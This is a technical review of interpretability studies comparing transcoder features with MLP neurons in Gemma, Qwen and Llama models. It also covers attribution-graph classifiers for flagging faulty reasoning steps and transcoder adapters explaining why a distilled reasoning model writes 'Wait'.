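
Shabalin and Piotrowski asked how much of a trained transcoder consists of neurons the model already had. To compare the transcoder with those neurons, they first had to find the residual stream direction that a gated neuron responds to.

When a neuron is strongly active, σ(g) is usually close to 1, so the activation is roughly g × u. If W_gate and W_up are the directions that g and u read, the activation increases fastest along

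u × W_gate + g × W_up

If g and u are about equally large, this is the direction W_up + W_gate when u is positive and W_up − W_gate when u is negative. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore treat each neuron as two units, one for positive and one for negative activations. The two units have different encoder directions and opposite decoder directions.

A transcoder feature counts as a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder both have a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 (depending on the analysis) with the input and output weights, respectively, of the same neuron. Matches this close are practically impossible by chance. In Gemma 3 4B, whose residual stream has 2,560 dimensions, the cosine similarity of two random directions is typically about 0.02.

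They examined 13 publicly available transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. The table gives results for some of them at the 0.6 threshold, in a layer about two thirds of the way through the model:

| Model | Share of the dictionary | Share of activations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% |
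| Qwen 3 14B | 11.8% | 57.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.2% | 59.2% |

Neuron features are a minority of each dictionary, but they are active far more often than the other features. Their share of activations depends on the threshold. At a threshold of 0.7, averaged over the second half of each model's layers, they account for 14% to 59% of activations, with a mean of 44% across the 13 transcoders.

They also make up roughly 40% to 75% of the feature nodes in the last third of an attribution graph's layers, but at most 33% in the first third. The late part of an ordinary transcoder graph is therefore already largely a graph of neurons.

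Neuron features copy their neurons only approximately. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, a neuron feature typically fires about a third as often as the matching neuron, on a subset of the same texts.

### Predicting the output without rebuilding the layer

Shabalin and Piotrowski then tested a modified version of the 2025 baseline, keeping only the most active neurons in each layer (32 to 128 per token) and setting the rest to zero. Like Ameisen and colleagues, they found that this method was worse than a transcoder at reconstructing the layer's output and preserving the model's predictions. They measured the change in predictions with the KL divergence, which is zero when two models give every next token the same probability.

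They next multiplied each layer's pruned output by a trained matrix, which changes the neurons' combined output but not which neurons are active. The KL divergence fell below that of the transcoders, but the reconstruction error remained considerably higher than theirs. The same drop in KL divergence appeared in several model families.

The two measures can disagree because later layers don't use every part of an MLP's output equally. An error in a direction they don't use raises the reconstruction error without affecting the prediction. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders learn improves reconstruction but is irrelevant to the model's behaviour.

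The comparison favours the neurons in one respect, because the researchers trained the correction partly to lower the KL divergence and gave the transcoders no similar correction. A transcoder with the same correction might have matched the neurons.

The replacement score measures how much of the influence on the answer avoids error nodes. Google's Gemma Scope transcoders scored higher than neurons when each graph kept 10 to 100 units per token, but transcoders trained with TopK did not.

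The neuron graphs were still useful despite their lower score. In one experiment, Gemma 3 27B worked on impossible number puzzles while a user kept rejecting its answers, and it often produced text that a judge model rated as distressed. Shabalin and Piotrowski used a neuron graph to find 41 neurons related to apology and distress. When they multiplied these neurons' output weights by −4, the share of conversations rated 5 or more out of 10 for distress fell from 66% to 31%. Scores on two general benchmarks stayed the same.

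### Jacobians

Olah had trained toy transcoders to match a layer's Jacobian, its response to small changes in the input. Shabalin and Piotrowski used the same comparison to test transcoders that others had already trained. If feature f has encoder e_f and decoder d_f, the transcoder's Jacobian is the sum over the active features:

J = Σ_f d_f e_fᵀ

Because this is a sum, they could also calculate it for only some of the features. They then took the cosine similarity with the true Jacobian. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the results were as follows:

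| Features included | Alignment with the MLP layer |
|---|---|
| All | About 0.3 |
| Neuron features only | About 0.3 |
| All others | About 0.05 |

The later layers of larger Gemma 3 models, except the last few, showed much the same pattern. Keeping an equal number of actual neurons gave an alignment 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the full transcoder did.

Neurons score higher partly because the pruned layer's Jacobian consists of terms from the true one. This is a less convincing explanation for the other features' low score, since they should also have added to the alignment if they correctly described combinations of neurons. But the Jacobian covers only small changes, and Shabalin and Piotrowski did not test whether transcoders also respond wrongly to the large changes that researchers make in interventions.

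They also found that in two cross-layer transcoders (CLTs), the more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron, with correlations from −0.59 to −0.93. They see this as a preliminary sign that the cross-layer connections are unfaithful. But the pattern could also arise from faithful connections, because a feature that correctly combines similar neurons from several layers would not closely match any one of them.

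### Training again with another seed

A feature that reflects something real in the model should reappear when researchers retrain the transcoder with a different random seed. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested this in the same layer of Gemma 3 4B by training pairs of TopK transcoders that differed only in the seed. They counted a feature as stable if the other transcoder had a feature with a similar encoder and decoder.

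| Dictionary size | Stable features | Neuron features | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 |

Even in a dictionary of a million features, only about 22,000 were stable. The layer has 10,240 neurons, or 20,480 units if each neuron's positive and negative activations are counted separately, so the larger dictionary found only slightly more stable features than the number of units the neurons could already provide.

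This result does not hold for JumpReLU transcoders. Of 262,000 features, about 67,000 were stable and only 13,000 were neuron features. At least four fifths of the stable features are therefore not neuron features, and Shabalin and Piotrowski do not determine what they are. The claim in their abstract that only neuron features correspond stably to something in the MLP layer is too strong for these transcoders.

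The training method may explain some of the instability. In a TopK transcoder, the encoders of neuron features ended up nearly at right angles to their starting directions, while those of other features stayed fairly close to their random starting directions, with a median cosine similarity of 0.48. In the JumpReLU transcoder, the encoders of most active features of both kinds moved far from their starting directions.

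### Llama's addition neurons

The arithmetic case can be compared with a known mechanism. Feucht and colleagues had already identified 28 addition neurons in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B. These neurons write to a 16-dimensional part of the residual stream.

Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for transcoder features that write to the same 16 dimensions. They found between 48 and 87 such features in each of three transcoders. In the transcoder with 87, the decoders of 63 features were each closely aligned with one of the 28 neurons. Plots of these features' activations over all pairs of numbers from 1 to 99 also resembled the plots for the matching neurons, with an average correlation of 0.78. The other 24 features were less closely aligned, and only ten of them were active on any of the addition prompts.

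They then subtracted the features' contributions from the original layer's output:

| Removed | Accuracy on addition |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.3% |
| All 87 features | 30.6% |
| The 63 closely aligned features | 75.2% |
| The other 24 features | No noticeable change |
| The 28 neurons | 23.6% |

Removing all 87 features lowered accuracy nearly as much as removing the neurons, so the transcoder had captured most of the mechanism. But the paper's main text says accuracy fell to 30.6% because of neuron features, and the separate tests do not support this. Removing the 63 closely aligned features lowered accuracy by only 19 percentage points, and even reversing their contributions left it at 43.7%.

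The two groups have a much larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects, perhaps because either group can partly make up for the loss of the other. Shabalin and Piotrowski regard the 24 weaker features as artefacts of incomplete training, but the combined result makes those features hard to dismiss.

### Line breaks

When text has a fixed line width, a language model has to keep track of how many characters the current line already contains. According to Shabalin and Piotrowski, Gurnee and colleagues found features in Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025 that are most active at particular character positions. One feature might peak early in the line and another later, and together they allow the model to predict the line break.

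Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for similar features in Gemma 3 4B using passages from *Pride and Prejudice* wrapped into lines of 30 to 80 characters. They recorded how often each feature fired and how active each neuron was at each position. In layer 20, seven of the eight features with the clearest peaks followed the curve of a single neuron. Most of the seven also matched the neuron's weights.

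The eight were the cleanest examples from one layer. Across all layers, 142 features passed a looser test for having a peak, and only 27 were neuron features. Many of the 142 had broad or untidy curves, so they may not be real position features. Layer 20 also may not be the most important layer to study, because the representation of position had a stronger effect on the model's predictions in layers 0 to 5, where neuron features are rarer.

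### Word pairs and the word "red"

Some concepts seem to have no neuron of their own. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security". For each pair, they chose the unit in the first six layers that best distinguished texts containing the pair from texts containing only one of the words. They then checked whether the pair appeared in the text that most strongly activated that unit.

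| Model | Neurons | Transcoder features |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.0% | 75.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.6% | 21.7% |

This is the clearest advantage for transcoders in the paper, but it depends on the training method. The Qwen transcoder that reached 21.7% was trained so that smaller parts of its dictionary would also work on their own. An ordinary TopK transcoder for Qwen reached only 2.6%.

Neurons do contain the information in a distributed form, since a few of them together could usually detect a pair. On 113 broader classification tasks, such as recognising sentiment or programming languages, the best single neuron matched or beat the best transcoder feature in all eight models tested. But a classifier may succeed by using a unit that only correlates with the concept, so the strongest example is a useful extra check.

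Transcoders can also separate the meanings of a polysemantic neuron. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons are active in layer 22. One responds to both "red" and "transparent", another to colours in general, and the third to similar-looking words such as "red" and "ted". In one transcoder, two features respond only to "red" in their strongest examples. The decoder of one is approximately

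0.68 × (red or transparent) + 0.38 × (colours) + two smaller terms

This combination has a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the feature's decoder, compared with 0.73 for the first neuron alone. The feature apparently uses the colour neuron to separate "red" from "transparent". In the Gemma Scope transcoder, however, the corresponding feature kept both meanings, so not every dictionary separates them. Shabalin and Piotrowski studied only this prompt in detail.

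How readable a neuron is also depends on how active it is. In another test, a judge model was given ten texts for each of two units and had to match an eleventh text to the right unit. It was about equally accurate for neurons and features when the texts came from their strongest activations. When the texts came from the whole range of activations, accuracy fell noticeably more for neurons than for features. An analyst who labels a neuron from its strongest examples may therefore misread it on a prompt where it is only moderately active. These tests were all automated, and the researchers did no systematic evaluation with human judges.

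### Models with many experts

All 13 transcoders come from dense models, which use all their neurons on every token, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Most leading open models are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many small MLPs. Their layers can contain so many neurons that a transcoder would have few features left after copying them all. For example, one layer of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has 131,584 neurons. At two features per neuron, copying them would take about as many features as a typical transcoder has (262,144).

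A transcoder trained on such a layer fell short of even that, with matching features for only 25.6% of the neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski recommend training transcoders with at least four times as many features as the layer has neurons, which makes them impractical for these models. Neurons may also be more specific in these models. In Gemma 4 26B-A4B, which has 128 of these small MLPs in each layer, the word-pair test succeeded for 20.1% of pairs without a transcoder.

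## Detecting reasoning errors from graph structure

In nearly every case so far, a person or a language model had to work out what the nodes of a graph represent. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) skipped this step in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*. They summarised each graph as a list of statistics, such as its number of nodes and its density, and trained a classifier to predict from this list whether a step in a model's written reasoning is correct.

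### From a graph to a verdict

Zhao and colleagues trained a transcoder for each MLP layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, each with 131,072 features, of which 128 are active per token. The model then worked step by step through true-or-false expressions, arithmetic with single-digit numbers, and grade-school word problems from GSM8K. For each step, the researchers used *circuit-tracer* to compute a graph at the step's last token, then pruned it.

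The classifier receives three groups of statistics:

- The first group covers the number of nodes and the model's confidence, measured by the probability of the most likely next token and by how widely the probabilities are spread.
- The second covers the activations and influence of the features, the influence of the error nodes, and the number of features in each layer.
- The third covers the graph's shape, including its density and the shortest path from a prompt token to the output.

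None of these statistics depends on what a feature means. If a graph about multiplication and a graph about verb endings had the same statistics, the classifier would classify them the same way.

Most steps are correct, so the researchers measured performance by AUROC, the chance that the classifier rates a random incorrect step as more suspicious than a random correct one. Guessing gives 50%. The table compares the classifier with the best method that needs no training, and with the better of two probes trained on the model's average activations during the step:

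| Task | Steps | Incorrect | Graph classifier | Best untrained method | Best probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True or false | 126,624 | 0.2% | 75.9% | 58.8% | 53.6% |
| Arithmetic | 155,434 | 1.2% | 92.5% | 76.5% | 54.4% |
| GSM8K | 8,737 | 6.6% | 70.2% | 62.6% | 56.0% |

The probes do surprisingly badly, given that *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) cites work in which probes scored above 90% when they read activations at intermediate answers. The tasks differ, but the probes here may be a weak baseline. Logistic regression on the graph statistics still reached 89.5% on arithmetic, so the type of classifier does not explain the gap between the probes and the graph-based method.

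A classifier with an AUROC of 92.5% would still raise many false alarms. Out of 10,000 arithmetic steps, about 120 are incorrect. To catch 114 of them (95%), the classifier would also flag about 3,660 correct steps, so only 3% of the steps it flagged would be incorrect. Zhao and colleagues present the method as a research tool rather than a practical verifier, partly because computing a graph for every step takes orders of magnitude more resources than the alternatives.

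The labels are another weak point. For the two artificial tasks, the researchers kept a step only if a larger Llama model and a program agreed on whether it was correct. Llama got the final answer wrong on nearly 4,000 true-or-false expressions, but only about 250 incorrect steps remained after this filtering, and roughly 50 of those would be in the test set.

GSM8K has the opposite problem. Only the larger Llama model labelled these steps, and it marked about 577 as incorrect. The researchers discarded everything after the first error, so each solution has at most one incorrect step. But Llama got only about 320 of the 1,319 test questions wrong. If it wrote one solution per question, more than 250 of the "incorrect" steps belong to solutions that end with the right answer. Llama may have recovered from some of these errors, but others are probably labelling mistakes.

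### One classifier per task

A general sign of faulty reasoning should carry over from one task to another. For the most part, it did not:

| Trained on | True or false | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| True or false | 75.9% | 69.6% | 44.4% |
| Arithmetic | 61.6% | 92.5% | 57.0% |
| GSM8K | 45.8% | 55.1% | 70.2% |
| All three | 65.2% | 90.5% | 70.6% |

Two of the scores are below 50%, so a pattern that suggests an error on one task can slightly suggest a correct step on another. Zhao and colleagues conclude that different kinds of reasoning fail in structurally different ways. The classifier might also have learned which steps are hard in each task, which would not transfer either.

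### Code and retrieved documents

*CodeCircuit* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to short programs written by Gemma 2 2B, with one graph per line of code. The graph classifier's AUROC was 79.9% for Python, 72.2% for C++ and 68.1% for Java, while the best baselines reached 51.4%, 59.1% and 57.5%. However, unlike the baselines, the classifier had learned from labelled examples. When trained on one programming language and tested on another, it scored between 53% and 62%.

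The labels in this study make the results hard to interpret. GPT-4o checked each program, and once a line violated the task, every later line also counted as wrong. Later lines are therefore more likely to be labelled incorrect. They also follow more text and so have more active features, the number of which is one of the statistics. A classifier that only estimated a line's position would beat chance. The AUROC rose from about 80% to nearly 92% as programs grew from 10 to 30 lines. He et al. take this as a sign that the method becomes more reliable on complex code, but the labelling rule could produce the same trend.

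In *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama 3 8B answers questions using retrieved documents. They merged all the features at each token position and layer into one node. For each of three question sets, they compared 500 correct answers with 500 incorrect ones, which avoids the problem of rare errors. The graphs for correct answers had longer paths and more connections, and depended less on a single dominant node.

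A neural network trained on half of these graphs classified the other half with 11.53% better accuracy, on average, than the only baseline, Llama's own yes-or-no judgement of its answers. Llama wrote out its reasoning before answering, so longer paths could simply reflect longer answers.

Sorting errors by type may be harder than separating them from correct answers. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined the graphs of 23 failures by a small Qwen3 model and found no cleanly separated groups. Grouping the graphs by how influence builds up over the layers gave completely different results from grouping them by where the influence comes from. The sample is small, and these graphs use relevance propagation instead of transcoders.

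### What a good score can mean

Suppose Llama makes most of its arithmetic mistakes when it multiplies large numbers. The graphs for these multiplications could look different from those for easy additions, whether or not the answer is right. A classifier that recognised difficult multiplications would then score well without detecting how the mistakes arise.

One of Zhao and colleagues' own experiments suggests that something like this is happening. They also computed each graph at the end of the previous step, before the model had written any of the step in question:

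| Graph computed | True or false | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 68.7% | 86.0% | 70.3% |
| After the step | 75.9% | 92.5% | 70.2% |

The earlier graph cannot contain the mistaken calculation, but it has most of the later graph's power to predict errors, and on GSM8K it predicts them just as well. It might reflect a bad plan for the next step, but it could equally reflect that step's difficulty. The later graph doesn't trace how the model produced the wrong number either, because it is built at the last token of the step and explains the prediction of the token after it.

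The paper includes some partial controls. The classifier kept its advantage when the researchers looked separately at expressions with five, seven and ten operators, though each set still contains easy and hard steps. Leaving out the first group of statistics, which includes the model's confidence, lowered the arithmetic score only to 89.6%. Leaving out the third group, which describes the graph's shape, had the smallest effect, with a score of 90.9%. The graph's structure therefore contributes less to the method's success than the paper's language suggests.

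Research on probes has developed stricter controls, such as training a second classifier on the text alone. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) trains this classifier on features such as a question's length, subject and keywords, and counts a probe as evidence about the model's internal state only to the extent that it beats this baseline. Such baselines can be strong. In *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), using answer length to detect a Llama model's made-up answers gave an average AUROC of 67%, compared with 68% for one specialised method and 78% for the best method.

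A second control removes differences in difficulty by comparing a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) did this with 237 pairs of answers. A probe on the model's activations picked the correct answer in 71% of pairs, so it had detected more than difficulty. But a simple classifier based on word frequencies in the same stretch of text picked it in 76%. In 78% of pairs, the result appeared later in the correct answer than in the incorrect one, and the probe's signal tracked this timing.

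None of the three graph studies reports either control. A suitable test would sample the same step from Llama several times with the same preceding text, keep the cases where the step is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, and check whether adding the graph improves a classifier that already has the text of the step. Without such a test, the scores show that graphs contain information related to errors, but not that this information is about the faulty computation.

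### Correcting a flagged step

Even if the classifier passed these controls, identifying a mechanism would require an intervention. Zhao and colleagues describe two. In the first, Llama had to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It correctly added 5 and 9, but then multiplied 14 by 7 instead of adding 7. The classifier flagged this step, and its most important statistics indicated an unusually high activation in a late layer. The researchers found a feature there associated with multiplication. When they set that feature to zero, Llama wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and reached the correct answer, 147.

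In the second example, Llama had to evaluate −(5 + (4 × 9)). It reached 41, then subtracted 41 from −1 and got −42. Amplifying a multiplication feature made it multiply 41 by −1 instead, giving the correct answer, −41.

These experiments show that multiplication features influence which operation Llama chooses. They are weaker evidence for the paper's claim that the error signatures themselves play a causal role. Switching off a last-layer feature that promotes multiplication should make multiplication less likely, whatever the shape of the graph. The paper does not report how often such changes correct a flagged step, how often they spoil a correct one, or whether suppressing other active features would also have worked. The researchers also had to know what the feature meant to choose it, and the classifier does not use that information.

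He and colleagues describe one corrected bug in detail, in a binary search, and mention other successful corrections without saying how many. Guo and colleagues tested their intervention more widely, on 667 questions. They had found that wrong answers were associated with weak processing of the question and early reliance on the retrieved text. So in the lower layers they strengthened attention among the question's tokens and weakened attention to the retrieved documents, and in higher layers they strengthened the link between the question and the answer being written. Accuracy rose from 56.5% to 61.6%. But they designed the intervention after analysing what appear to be the same questions, and did not compare it with other ways of rescaling attention.

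### Why a reasoning model writes "Wait"

Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, also studied written reasoning, but they read the graphs. They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained further on long reasoning transcripts. Such models often write "Wait" or "Hmm" partway through their reasoning and then reconsider it.

An ordinary transcoder would describe everything the MLP layers do, including what they did before this training. A transcoder adapter learns only the difference. Each layer keeps the original model's MLP and adds a small transcoder T, trained so that

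MLP_original(x) + T(x) ≈ MLP_reasoning(x)

The difference is much simpler than a whole layer. The adapters average 0.1 to 10 active features per token in each layer, compared with 20 to 200 for typical transcoders. With the adapters, the model's most likely next token differs from the reasoning model's on 9% to 14% of tokens. Without them, but with the reasoning model's attention layers, it differs on 28.5%. The adapters also reproduce the long responses and usually recover 50% to 90% of the gain in accuracy.

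Only about 8% of the features in one adapter seemed directly related to reasoning, a rough estimate based on a language model's classification of 7,000 features. Many more respond to technical content or ordinary language, which suggests that training the adapter may have added more subject knowledge than new ways of reasoning.

The main graph comes from a competition problem that asks for the sum of certain number bases. After about 1,100 tokens, the model correctly concludes that the sum is 70, and its most likely next token is "Wait". The graph shows no sign that the model is checking its answer, since it contains no meaningful contribution from the "70" and no features for verification or doubt. The prediction comes mainly from features that promote words like "Wait". These features receive input directly from the tokens of the text and from features active only on the formatting tokens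 around the prompt.

The graph shows only features that the training added, so a check carried out by the original MLP layers would not appear as a node. It also does not explain changes in the attention layers. Hu and colleagues therefore predicted from the graph that the two groups of features together would be enough to make the model hesitate.

They selected 4,812 features that promote one of four hesitation words and 811 that respond to the formatting, about 2.4% of all the features in the adapter. They then removed these groups from the full adapter, or added them to a model with the reasoning model's attention layers and the original MLP layers:

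| Change | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|
| Full adapter | 5.5 |
| Without the hesitation features | 1.5 |
| Without either group | 0.5 |
| No adapter | Near 0 |
| Only the formatting features added | 0.2 |
| Only the hesitation features added | 1.5 |
| Both groups added | 8.2 |

The first result is almost guaranteed, because the researchers chose the hesitation features that promote these words. The last result is more informative. Intervening on both groups together had a far larger effect than the sum of their separate effects, as the connections in the graph imply. Adding or removing even 50,000 random features had smaller effects. Neither intervention in the arithmetic study had a random-feature control.

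Removing both groups also shortened responses by more than half, without lowering accuracy on three of four benchmarks. On the fourth, a set of 2025 competition problems, accuracy fell from 26% to 20%, so some of the hesitation may be useful on hard questions. Suppressing the same features in the reasoning model itself also shortened its responses and slightly lowered its accuracy.
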